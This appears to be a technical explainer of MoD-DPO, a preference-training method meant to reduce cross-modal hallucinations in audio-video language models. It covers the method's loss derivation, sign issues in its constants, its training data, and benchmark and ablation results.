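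For the barking video and the question "Is a dog visible?", a model in training might give "No" a probability of 0.7 on the clean inputs, 0.9 when noise covers the barking and 0.5 when noise covers the picture. The reference model gives it 0.4. The model's clean output then diverges by 0.184 nats from the reference model, 0.154 from the output with noisy sound and 0.082 from the output with a noisy picture. Multiplied by their weights, these divergences contribute −0.0184, −0.0031 and +0.0041 to the objective. In this example, the reference-model term is about four to six times as large in magnitude as either of the new terms.

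### The best model for this objective

For one set of inputs, write $p(y)$ for the model's output on the clean inputs. Each divergence is a sum of $p\ln p$ minus $p$ times the logarithm of another distribution. The objective therefore contains $p\ln p$ three times, with the coefficients $-\beta$, $-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$. Collecting these terms gives

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,s(y)-\tau\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y),\qquad \tau=\beta+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$$

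$$s(y)=r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\ln\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\ln\pi_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)$$

The first part of $J$ is the average of a score $s$. The second is $\tau$ times the entropy of $p$, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ must be zero:

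$$s(y)-\tau\big(\ln p(y)+1\big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives the optimal policy:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\;e^{r(y)/\tau}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\;\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}/\tau}\;\pi_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)^{-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}/\tau}$$

With the paper's settings, $\tau$ is 0.07 and the last three exponents are 1.43, 0.29 and −0.71. The best model stays close to the reference model and to the answer it would give with noisy sound. The negative exponent pushes it away from the answer it would give with a noisy picture.

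If the reward for "No" in the barking example is 0.1 higher than the reward for "Yes", the standard objective is optimal when the model gives "No" a probability of 0.64. With the two extra terms and the probabilities above, the optimal probability is 0.81.

Pushing the model away from its noisy-picture answer can also do harm. A model given only noise might well say that no dog is visible. If it gives "No" a probability of 0.9, the same formula puts the best probability of "No" for the clean video at 0.48, making the correct answer slightly less likely than the wrong one. This happens because the objective rewards the model for answering differently on the clean video than on noise. Like the KL measure of sensitivity, the bonus counts a shift in any direction.

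### From the implied reward to the loss

The remaining steps follow the derivation of DPO. Solving the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\tau\ln\pi_\theta(y)-\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\ln\pi_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\ln\pi_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)+W$$

where $W$ is the same for every response to the same inputs and cancels, as the term with $Z(x)$ does in DPO. Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of the model in training on the clean inputs, $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of the reference model, $\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$ the log-ratio with noisy sound and $\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$ the log-ratio with a noisy picture. The loss for one pair is then

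$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MoD}}=-\ln\sigma(u),\qquad u=\tau\ell-\beta\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$$

Writing out $\tau$ and regrouping makes the argument easier to read:

$$u=\beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{inv}})-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{sens}})$$

The first term is the argument of the ordinary DPO loss. The second is zero if noise in the soundtrack doesn't change the log-ratio, and the third is zero if noise in the picture doesn't change it.

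Because of the minus sign before the third term, $u$ falls and the loss rises when noise in the picture makes the model less sure of the right answer, even though the model should become less sure. The sign is correct because DPO and its relatives fit the reward that would make the current model optimal. The objective already includes a bonus for sensitivity, so it takes less reward to explain why a sensitive model prefers the right answer. The implied reward gap between the two responses is then smaller than the label requires, and training raises the log-ratio on the clean inputs to make up the difference.

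The size of that increase also follows from the formula. Setting $u$ equal to a true reward gap $D$ and solving for $\ell$ gives

$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{D}{\beta}+0.2\,(\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}-\ell)+0.5\,(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{sens}})$$

The first two terms are the target of ordinary DPO. If noise in the picture lowers the log-ratio by 3 nats, MoD-DPO's target is 1.5 nats higher than DPO's. If noise in the soundtrack raises the log-ratio by 3 nats, because the barking was making the model more likely to answer "Yes", the target rises by 0.6 nats.

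### Two printed values of the constant

The published versions of Chaubey and colleagues' paper define $\tau$ differently. Version 1, of 3 March 2026, defines it as $\beta+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$, which comes to 0.17. Version 2, of 27 March, uses the minus sign in the definition below the loss but keeps the old sum below the optimal policy. The supplement to the version for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, uses the minus sign in its derivation.

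A simple case confirms that the minus sign is correct. Suppose all responses earn the same reward, and the reference model and both corrupted inputs give "No" a probability of 0.7. The three divergences then combine into one penalty, $-0.07\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, for moving away from 0.7, so the best model should also answer "No" with a probability of 0.7. With $\tau=0.07$, the three exponents in the optimal policy add up to 1 and the formula gives 0.7. With $\tau=0.17$, they add up to 0.41 and it gives 0.59.

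It is unclear whether the plus sign was only a misprint or was also in the training code. The March version of the project page, *Towards Mitigating Cross-modal Hallucinations in Omni LLMs using Modality Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026), did not link to any code. In late May, Chaubey's GitHub profile, ac-alpha, listed the paper but did not pin a repository for it.

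The table shows the effect of the value. In each row, the clean and reference log-ratios are both 2. The weight is $1-\sigma(u)$, as in DPO.

| Effect of the noise | $u$ with $\tau=0.07$ | Weight | $u$ with $\tau=0.17$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input's noise changes the log-ratio | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Noisy picture lowers it to −1 | −0.15 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Noisy sound lowers it to −1 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
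| Noisy sound raises it to 5 | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

With the correct constant, a model that matches its reference and ignores all noise has an argument of zero, as in DPO at the start of training. The larger constant adds $2\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\ell$, which is 0.2 here, so the pair counts as partly learned before training begins. It also makes each step longer, because $\tau$ multiplies the gradient. In the first row, the product of constant and weight is 0.035 with the correct constant and 0.077 with the larger one. Both push the model towards the chosen response, so the error would change the speed of training and the balance between pairs, but not the direction.

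### What one training step changes

The reference model and the outputs on corrupted inputs are constants during a training step, so only $\ell$ has a gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MoD}}=-\tau\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\ell$$

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid a,v,q)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid a,v,q)$$

The direction $\nabla_\theta\ell$ is the same as in ordinary DPO and depends only on the clean inputs. The noisy inputs appear only inside $\sigma(u)$, so they change only the pair's weight. In the table's second row, strong sensitivity to the picture raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and makes the step about 7% longer.

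The pass counts in the supplement are consistent with this. Chaubey and colleagues count six forward passes through the model being trained per training iteration, which corresponds to two responses with three versions of the inputs. They count only two backward passes, the same as for DPO. OmniDPO needs four forward and four backward passes because it also computes gradients through noisy inputs.

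A two-parameter model shows what this means for learning. Its log-ratio is $b+we$, where $e$ is 1 for a clear picture and 0 for noise. The parameter $b$ is the model's preference for the chosen answer without the picture, and $w$ is how much a clear picture adds to it. A model with $b=2$ and $w=0$ does not use the picture, while one with $b=-1$ and $w=3$ depends on it heavily. Both have a log-ratio of 2 on the clean video, and they correspond to the first two rows of the table.

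A step on this pair raises $b$ and $w$ by equal amounts in either model. The increase is 0.035 times the learning rate in the model that ignores the picture and 0.038 times in the other. The reweighting changes how fast $b$ and $w$ rise, but it doesn't make $w$ rise faster than $b$. In mDPO's conditional term, which has gradients through both versions of the picture, $b$ cancels and training raises only $w$.

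The MoD-DPO loss also doesn't rule out a model that ignores its inputs. For such a model, $\ell$, $\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$ are equal, so $u$ reduces to $\beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is the DPO argument, and DPO doesn't rule out such a model either.

Allowing gradients through the noisy inputs would not repair this loss, because training could then lower it by doing the opposite of what the method is for. Since $u$ contains $+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$ and $-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$, training could make the model more confident in the chosen answer when the picture is noise, or less confident when the soundtrack is noisy. MoD-DPO therefore has to hold the corrupted outputs fixed, which is also why its training is indirect.

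The reweighting can still matter, especially late in training and for long responses, whose log-ratios can reach tens of nats. Suppose $\ell$ has grown to 20 while $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is still 2, and noise in the soundtrack leaves $\ell$ unchanged. If noise in the picture also leaves it unchanged, $u$ is 1.8 and the pair's weight is down to 0.14. If the noisy picture reduces the log-ratio to zero, $u$ is 0.8 and the weight is 0.31. Pairs on which the model already uses the right input therefore keep contributing to training for longer. This further reinforces the network features that produced those answers, which may help with other questions too, although the formula does not guarantee it.

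Pairs on which the irrelevant input misleads the model also gain weight. If the barking pulls the model towards "Yes", covering it with noise raises the log-ratio for "No", as in the table's last row. But if a soundtrack happens to help the model reach the right answer, noise lowers the log-ratio and the pair loses weight. The penalty in the objective applies to shifts in both directions, but the loss speeds up learning when the irrelevant input misleads the model and slows it when the input helps.

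Much of the separation between inputs must therefore come from the preference pairs. In one training example, a machine whirrs on the soundtrack and the question is "Is the sewing machine visible in the video?" The chosen response is yes, with a description of an embroidery machine stitching a logo onto a cap. The rejected response is no, with the claim that one can only hear a machine. Chaubey and colleagues deliberately construct rejected responses from the content of the irrelevant input, and often combine sound and pictures from different files. Ordinary DPO on such pairs already trains the model not to use the sound to answer a question about the picture.

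### When the sensitivity weight is too large

The constant $\tau$ is the weight on entropy in the objective. It shrinks as $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ grows, and with the paper's other settings it reaches zero at $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}=0.12$. When $\tau$ is positive, the objective has a single best distribution, which puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response as $\tau$ approaches zero. At zero the entropy term is gone, so only the top-scoring response, or several in a tie, can have nonzero probability.

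Below zero, the objective rewards certainty, so the best choice is still to put all the probability on one response. But the formula for $p^*$ now gives the distribution that minimizes the objective, because setting the derivative to zero can find a minimum as well as a maximum.

The table shows this for two responses, where the better one scores 0.1 higher. For simplicity, the gap is the same in every row, although in practice it also depends on $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$.

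| $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ | $\tau$ | Best probability for the better response | Value from the formula | A training step favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Chosen response |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Chosen response |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Chosen response |
| 0.12 | 0 | 1 | Undefined | Neither |
| 0.15 | −0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | Rejected response |

The last column follows from the gradient, which is proportional to $\tau$. At $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}=0.12$ the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. Above that value, the loss trains the model to prefer the responses labeled worse. With the plus sign from version 1, $\tau$ would be 0.27 at $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}=0.15$, and the model would learn to prefer the responses labeled better. A run with a weight above 0.12 would therefore show which constant the code contains.

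$\tau$ depends on the weights, which also complicates experiments that switch one term off. Setting $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ to zero raises $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.12, and setting $\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ to zero lowers it to 0.05. If the code uses the correct constant, removing a term changes the scale of every gradient as well as the weighting of pairs.

### Questions about sound, or about both inputs

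For a question about the sound, such as "Is a dog audible?", the same derivation applies with the inputs exchanged. The invariance term then uses the noisy picture and the sensitivity term uses the noisy soundtrack:

$$u^{a}=\tau\ell-\beta\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\ell(a,v')+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\ell(a',v)$$

Here $\ell(a,v')$ is the log-ratio with a clean soundtrack and a noisy picture. The total loss is the sum of the loss for questions about the picture and the loss for questions about the sound. It therefore trains the model to be invariant to a noisy soundtrack when the question is about the picture and sensitive to the same soundtrack when the question is about the sound, so it does not favour a model that ignores sound in general.

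The method has to know which input each question is about. In the training data this is simple, because every item either asks for a description of one input or asks whether something is visible or audible. Some other questions need both. To decide whether the dog in the picture is the one barking, a model has to look and listen. For such cases, Chaubey and colleagues offer an optional version that drops the invariance term and corrupts both inputs at once:

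$$u^{av}=\tau\ell-\beta\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\ell(a',v')$$

The supplement reuses $\tau$ here without redefining it, but its value has to change. Without the invariance term, $\tau=\beta-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$, or 0.05. If a program kept the old value of 0.07, the argument would be 0.04 instead of zero for a model whose log-ratio is 2 under every condition. The value of $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ at which $\tau$ reaches zero also falls from 0.12 to 0.10.

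The sensitivity bonus is a weak test of whether the model uses both inputs, because both are corrupted together. Suppose a model uses only the sound to decide whether the dog in the picture is barking. Its output changes when noise covers both the sound and the picture, so it earns the full bonus even though it ignores the picture. Separate terms for the noisy sound and the noisy picture would distinguish this model from one that uses both. Chaubey and colleagues leave it to future work to encourage helpful interactions between sound and picture while still suppressing spurious ones.

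### The language-prior penalty

MoD-DPO++ is MoD-DPO with an added penalty for relying on the language prior. The idea comes from the same group's earlier work on recognising emotions in video, *AVERE* (Chaubey, Pang and colleagues, 2026). *AVERE* gives the example of a model that associates "sad" with tears regardless of what the video shows, and it penalises a response if the model assigns it a high probability from the text of the prompt alone.

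In MoD-DPO++, the frozen reference model supplies these text-only probabilities, and the penalty has a weight $\gamma$ of 0.05. The paper prints the penalty as a separate term outside the log-sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MoD}}+\gamma\,C$$

Here $C$ stands for the part computed from the text-only probabilities. The responses come from a fixed dataset and the probabilities come from a frozen model, so $C$ does not depend on the model being trained and its gradient is zero. Taken literally, the formula makes MoD-DPO++ train exactly as MoD-DPO does.

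Chaubey and colleagues nevertheless report somewhat better results for MoD-DPO++ on most measures. Either their code applies the penalty differently from the printed formula, or the improvement has another cause, such as random variation between runs or a different length of training.

To have an effect, the penalty has to enter the objective before the derivation. There it would read

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)\big]$$

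This term does depend on the model in training, because the average is over that model's own responses. It subtracts $\gamma\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)$ from the score $s(y)$ in the optimal policy. Solving for the reward moves it to the other side of the equation, so in the loss it has a plus sign:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(u+\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{text}}\big),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{text}}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid q)}$$

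The new term is still a constant for each pair, but inside the log-sigmoid it acts as a margin. It changes how large the model's own log-ratio has to be before the loss on that pair becomes small.

Suppose the reference model, given only the question "Is a dog visible?", assigns 80% probability to "Yes". For the barking video the correct answer is "No", so $\ell_{\mathrm{text}}$ is $\ln(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$. If $u$ was zero, the argument falls to −0.069 and the pair's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52. For a video that does show a dog, $\ell_{\mathrm{text}}$ is +1.39 and the weight falls to 0.48. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the language prior is wrong and less to pairs where the question alone is enough to guess the answer.

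For the optimal policy, the penalty shifts the target for $\ell$ by $-(\gamma/\tau)\,\ell_{\mathrm{text}}$. With $\tau=0.07$, the shift is 0.99 nats towards "No" for both videos, which removes about 71% of the prior's preference for "Yes". With $\tau=0.17$, it would remove about 29%.

The sign is easy to get wrong because a programmer might expect to subtract a penalty inside the log-sigmoid too. Using $u-\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{text}}$ would raise the weight of the pair with the visible dog, lower the weight of the pair with the barking video, and move the target towards the language prior. With either sign, the effect grows with response length. If the text alone favours the rejected response by 20 nats, the correct sign raises the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.73, while the wrong sign lowers it to 0.27.

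## Did modality-decoupled training work in experiments?

Modality-decoupled training raised the accuracy of both models that Chaubey and colleagues tried it on, and it outperformed plain DPO and OmniDPO on most measures. Accuracy on questions about what is visible or audible was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than for the untrained models. The largest gain, 15 points on judging whether a soundtrack belongs to its video, is less certain because another team got a higher score from the same model without any training.

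### The training pairs

Chaubey and colleagues generated 18,112 preference pairs from 10,854 videos in three public collections (MSR-VTT, VALOR and AudioCaps), using other models instead of human annotators. Audio Flamingo 3 described each soundtrack, GPT-4o described the frames, and the image tagger RAM++ listed the objects in them. Most items combine picture and sound from different files, which the researchers report improved the results.

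GPT-4o then sorted the objects into those that are visible and making a sound, those visible but silent, and those audible but out of view. The researchers used these lists to build questions with fixed wording, such as "Is the dog visible in the video?"

GPT-4o also wrote the chosen and rejected responses, basing the rejected ones on the irrelevant input. Average accuracy on AVHBench fell from 80.4% to 77.9% when the rejected responses were instead unrelated to the video.

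Automatic labels can be wrong in ways that the pipeline doesn't catch. If the audio description omits a quiet engine, the pipeline treats the visible car as silent and records "No" as the correct answer to whether it is making a sound. GPT-4o checks that answer, but only against the same description. One of the worked examples in the sorting prompt is also doubtful. The example lists a man as an out-of-view source of chewing sounds, even though its caption mentions a man looking at a bike and its tags include "man". The pipeline's rules would therefore mark "No" as the correct answer to "Is the man visible in the video?"

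### Two benchmarks of yes/no questions

AVHBench has 5,302 questions about 2,136 videos, of which 1,030 have a soundtrack from a different video. Of the questions, 1,136 are about what is visible, 2,290 ask whether something is making a sound, and 1,876 ask whether the sound and picture match. "Yes" is correct for exactly half the questions in each group. Kim and colleagues generated the questions automatically, and human annotators corrected or discarded faulty ones.

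Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, introduced the other benchmark, CMM. It has 1,200 clips in six equal groups, with one "Yes" question and one "No" question per clip. Three groups test whether a model relies too much on one modality:

- **Visual dominance:** a hammer lies in view while a person talks, and the model reports hammering.
- **Audio dominance:** thunder is audible, and the model reports lightning that the video doesn't show.
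- **Language dominance:** someone skateboards with shoes on their fingers, and the model reports shoes on feet.

The other three groups test associations that a model picks up in training, such as reporting trees after hearing birds.

For AVHBench, Chaubey and colleagues use "precision" to mean accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "Yes", and "recall" to mean accuracy on those whose correct answer is "No". Normally, precision is the share of a model's "Yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "Yes" cases it finds. For the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni on visible objects, they report a precision of 76.8% and a recall of 91.6%. By the usual definitions, these would be 90.1% and 76.8%. Most of Kim and colleagues' own results follow the usual definitions, so the precision and recall columns in the two papers are not comparable.

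### Results on AVHBench and CMM

Chaubey and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open 8-billion-parameter omni model. They used the same preference data for DPO and OmniDPO, so a difference in accuracy between methods cannot come from better examples. The table gives percent accuracy on AVHBench, with accuracy on the "Yes" and "No" questions in brackets.

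| Model and training | Visible? | Audible? | Sound and picture match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 84.2 (76.8; 91.6) | 77.4 (94.9; 59.8) | 54.7 (9.8; 99.6) |
| DPO | 84.4 (75.4; 93.3) | 79.7 (93.5; 65.9) | 59.3 (19.8; 98.9) |
| OmniDPO | 85.3 (75.6; 95.1) | 80.8 (86.4; 75.2) | 61.5 (23.9; 99.1) |
| MoD-DPO | 87.7 (85.5; 89.8) | 82.5 (93.6; 71.4) | 69.1 (42.1; 96.0) |
| MoD-DPO++ | 88.2 (86.4; 90.0) | 83.4 (93.8; 73.0) | 69.7 (43.3; 96.0) |
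| MiniCPM-o 2.6, none | 83.4 (85.6; 81.2) | 74.5 (82.3; 66.8) | 54.3 (56.7; 51.8) |
| DPO | 82.9 (84.6; 81.3) | 75.9 (82.8; 68.9) | 54.6 (55.9; 53.2) |
| OmniDPO | 85.0 (86.2; 83.8) | 75.4 (80.6; 70.2) | 56.9 (57.8; 55.9) |
| MoD-DPO | 87.1 (89.3; 84.9) | 79.0 (82.2; 75.8) | 60.6 (62.2; 59.0) |
| MoD-DPO++ | 87.3 (88.9; 85.6) | 79.5 (82.4; 76.6) | 60.7 (61.9; 59.5) |

The paper reports 78.86 for MiniCPM-o with DPO on audible objects. This is probably a misprint for 75.86, the average of the model's "Yes" and "No" accuracies, so the table uses 75.86.

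MoD-DPO++ raised Qwen's accuracy on questions about whether an object was visible from 84.15% to 88.19%. The whole gain came from recognising objects that were in view. Accuracy fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.0%, on the "No" questions, which test for hallucination by asking about something audible but out of view. OmniDPO did better on those questions, at 95.1%, but missed about a quarter of the visible objects.

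After MoD-DPO++ training, Qwen wrongly reported a sound from a silent object in 27% of cases, down from 40%, and its accuracy on real sounds fell by only about one point. OmniDPO reduced false reports slightly further but lowered accuracy on real sounds by 8.6 points. For MiniCPM-o, MoD-DPO++ improved all six "Yes" and "No" scores.

The result tables contain no error bars. A rough calculation from the number of questions, treating the two models' answers as independent, gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 points for differences on visible objects and 2.2 points on audible ones. The Qwen gains over the untrained model are clearly larger. The leads over OmniDPO are 2.9 and 2.6 points, just outside the margins. The true sampling margins are probably narrower because both models answered the same questions, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. MoD-DPO++ leads MoD-DPO on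 visible objects by six questions out of 1,136.

On CMM, MoD-DPO++ raised Qwen's accuracy on "Yes" questions from 86.4% to 89.2% and on "No" questions from 84.6% to 87.2%. MiniCPM-o improved by similar amounts, from 85.6% to 88.3% and from 80.4% to 83.6%. Qwen improved most at rejecting sounds that only the picture suggested, where its accuracy on "No" questions rose from 67.7% to 75.1%.

Qwen barely improved in the language-dominance group, which the language-prior penalty should help most. Its scores rose from 74.2% to 74.9% on "Yes" questions and from 83.2% to 83.8% on "No" questions, a gain of about one question each. Adding the penalty helped this group most for MiniCPM-o, by 1.4 points, but for Qwen the group that tests associations between sound and language gained more. Chaubey and colleagues nonetheless write that the penalty helped the language-dominance group much more than the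 others.

Both benchmarks resemble the training data. The training questions use the same wording as AVHBench, and some of the training videos come from the same collections, VALOR and AudioCaps, although AVHBench uses their test splits and the training data uses their validation splits. CMM also takes some of its clips from AudioCaps. Kim and colleagues showed that such similarity can help a lot when they fine-tuned an older model, Video-LLaMA, on 87,624 automatically generated questions in the AVHBench format. Its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 79.1% on visible objects and from 50.2% to 76.6% on audible ones. Similarity cannot explain why MoD-DPO beat DPO on identical data, but it may have inflated the gains of all three methods over the original models.

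### The disputed baseline on matching

Qwen's accuracy at judging whether sound and picture match rose from 54.69% to 69.68%. This is a gain of 15 percentage points, which the paper describes as up to 27% because it measures the gain relative to the starting score. None of the training questions are about matching, so the result could mean that learning to separate the inputs also helps a model compare them.

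The numbers in brackets in the table suggest a simpler explanation, which is that training made Qwen less biased towards "No". Before training, it answered "No" to about 95% of the matching questions, including nine in ten of the pairs that did match. After training, it answered "No" to about 76%, and still rejected more than half of the true matches.

That bias may depend on how the testers asked the question and read the answer. In *Omni-Woodpecker*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and measured 74.5% on matching, higher than MoD-DPO++ reached. Their scores for visible and audible objects, 80.4% and 73.1%, were lower than Chaubey and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while Chaubey and colleagues searched the model's written reply for "Yes" or "No". The two teams' matching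 scores also differ by 12 points for Qwen3-Omni but by only one point for VITA-1.5.

The dispute affects the average that Chaubey and colleagues use in their ablations, which gives the three tasks equal weight. Qwen improved by 8.4 points on that average, but by 5.0 without matching.

The MiniCPM-o results are better evidence of improved matching, because the model had no strong bias towards either answer. Its accuracy rose by 6.4 points, with gains on both matching and mismatched pairs. For Qwen, a useful control would be to add a constant to the log-odds of "Yes" and measure how much of the gain this reproduces. Liu and colleagues ran this control for their own method, using questions with a single relevant modality. A constant shift towards "No" gained 0.6 points, while their method gained 2.9.

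### Effects on other tasks

Training a model to disregard one input didn't damage its ability to combine inputs on the general benchmarks reported on the project page, *Towards Mitigating Cross-modal Hallucinations in Omni LLMs using Modality Decoupled Preference Optimization*. DailyOmni tests sound and video together, MVBench tests video, and MMAU tests audio. Scores are percentages.

| Model and training | DailyOmni | MVBench | MMAU |
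|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 47.3 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 51.4 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| OmniDPO | 50.1 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 53.8 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, none | 30.6 | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 34.1 | 63.2 | 66.9 |
| OmniDPO | 34.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 36.6 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

The largest gains were on DailyOmni, but plain DPO produced more than half of the gain for each model, so much of the improvement came from the preference data or from preference tuning in general. On video, MoD-DPO++ raised Qwen's score by 1.4 points, while the other two methods lowered it slightly. For MiniCPM-o, OmniDPO did as well as MoD-DPO++.

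Training helped less in multi-turn conversations. On OmniDialog, Qwen scored 83.91% before training, 83.96% after MoD-DPO, 84.18% after OmniDPO, and 85.86% after MoD-DPO++.

### Which parts of the method help

Chaubey and colleagues switched off individual terms by setting their weights to zero. Qwen averaged 76% to 77% on AVHBench with only the sensitivity term or only the invariance term, 79.74% with both, and 80.42% with both plus the language-prior penalty. The two main terms therefore each seem to help on their own, and to help more when combined.

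However, this comparison's baseline is misleading. With all three weights at zero, MoD-DPO becomes plain DPO, but the 72.07% reported for that setting is the untrained model's score. Plain DPO averages 74.46% on the same three tasks, so the added terms account for about 6 points of the 8.4-point gain.

The corrected baseline also changes how the language-prior penalty compares with plain DPO. Without the other two terms, the penalty gave 73.88%, slightly less than DPO. On CMM it scored higher than DPO, with 86.9% versus 85.2% on "Yes" questions and 86.3% versus 84.6% on "No" questions.

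The type of corruption mattered about as much as the choice of terms. The main version adds noise in 500 small steps, as in the training of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The table shows Qwen's results with other corruptions.

| Corruption used in training | AVHBench average | CMM "Yes"; "No" |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 77.0 | 87.0; 86.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 79.9 | 88.8; 87.3 |
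| Random other clip | 79.0 | 88.4; 86.3 |
| Diffusion noise, 10 steps | 72.7 | 86.3; 84.9 |
| Diffusion noise, 50 steps | 76.9 | 87.1; 85.4 |
| Diffusion noise, 500 steps | 80.4 | 89.2; 87.2 |

Gaussian noise and 500-step diffusion noise gave nearly the same results, so the type of noise seems to matter less than removing the evidence. An all-zero input also removes the evidence but did worse, possibly because a blank input is easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues suspected the same of unrelated images in mDPO.

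With ten steps of noise, the noisy copies still resemble the originals, and the gain almost disappears. If the noise changed nothing, the loss would match DPO's except for the language-prior term, so the ten-step run roughly shows how DPO would perform with the same data and training time. The 500-step run scored 7.7 points higher than the ten-step run.

The effect is surprisingly large, because the noisy inputs in the printed loss change only the weight of each pair. Either the weighting matters more than one would expect from the simple examples in the derivation, or the code uses the noisy inputs in some other way.

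The ten-step run is useful because training length varied in the main comparison. MoD-DPO and MoD-DPO++ trained for one pass through the data, while DPO and OmniDPO trained for four. Chaubey and colleagues report that the loss levelled off after about 1,500 steps for MoD-DPO++, 3,000 for OmniDPO and 5,000 for DPO. MoD-DPO++ used about half as much computation as DPO to reach that point, but the losses have different formulas, so the models may not have learned equally much by then. DPO and OmniDPO may also have overfit during their four passes. Scores for all methods after the same number of steps would settle these questions.

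Chaubey and colleagues also tried adding the optional loss for questions that need both inputs, but this brought no significant gain. They compared the settings on AVHBench and CMM, the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the best setting may perform slightly better on those benchmarks than it would on new ones.

### Testing invariance and sensitivity directly

Chaubey and colleagues corrupted one input at a time and measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer, because a higher benchmark score doesn't show that a model has become invariant to one input and sensitive to another. The last column is the first change minus the second.

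| Qwen2.5-Omni | Relevant input corrupted | Irrelevant input corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.41 |
| After training | −2.48 | −0.25 | −2.23 |

With natural logarithms, a shift of −1.09 multiplies the likelihood by about 0.34, and a shift of −0.25 multiplies it by 0.78. Corrupting the irrelevant input did almost three-quarters as much damage as corrupting the relevant one before training, and a tenth as much after. Both changes are in the intended direction, and they are the most direct evidence that the method does what its objective describes.

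Although the paper presents this test under the heading "Robustness to Adversarial Inputs", the inputs are not adversarial in the usual sense, because nobody searched for a corruption that would make this particular model fail. The paper doesn't name the corruption, but it uses the same symbols for corrupted inputs as in training, so the test probably used the same kind of noise, which the model may have learned to recognise. A better test would use a corruption the model didn't see in training, such as a voice describing a dog that isn't there.

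AVHBench covers part of this gap, because many of its videos have natural but misleading soundtracks. To answer questions about those videos correctly, a model has to disregard real sounds, such as a bark.

Large shifts in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. For example, the noise may cover a misleading bark in one video and a helpful one in another. Averaging the absolute shifts would reveal these shifts.

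The large negative shift for the relevant input may also be a problem. On balanced questions, a model without evidence should give "Yes" and "No" equal probabilities, so the log-likelihood of a one-word answer should fall by at most 0.69. A fall of 2.48 would mean that the model often favours the wrong answer when it sees or hears only noise. The 0.69 limit does not apply if the scored answers are full sentences, because the shift then adds up over many words.

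Liu and colleagues used a different corruption on 1,000 inputs and counted changed answers. When they removed one input, the untrained Qwen changed its answer 31.3 percentage points more often if the question was about that input. By this measure, it already separated relevant from irrelevant input fairly well. Running a MoD-DPO model through the same test would show whether its improvement extends from noisy inputs to removed ones.

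### Follow-up work in 2026

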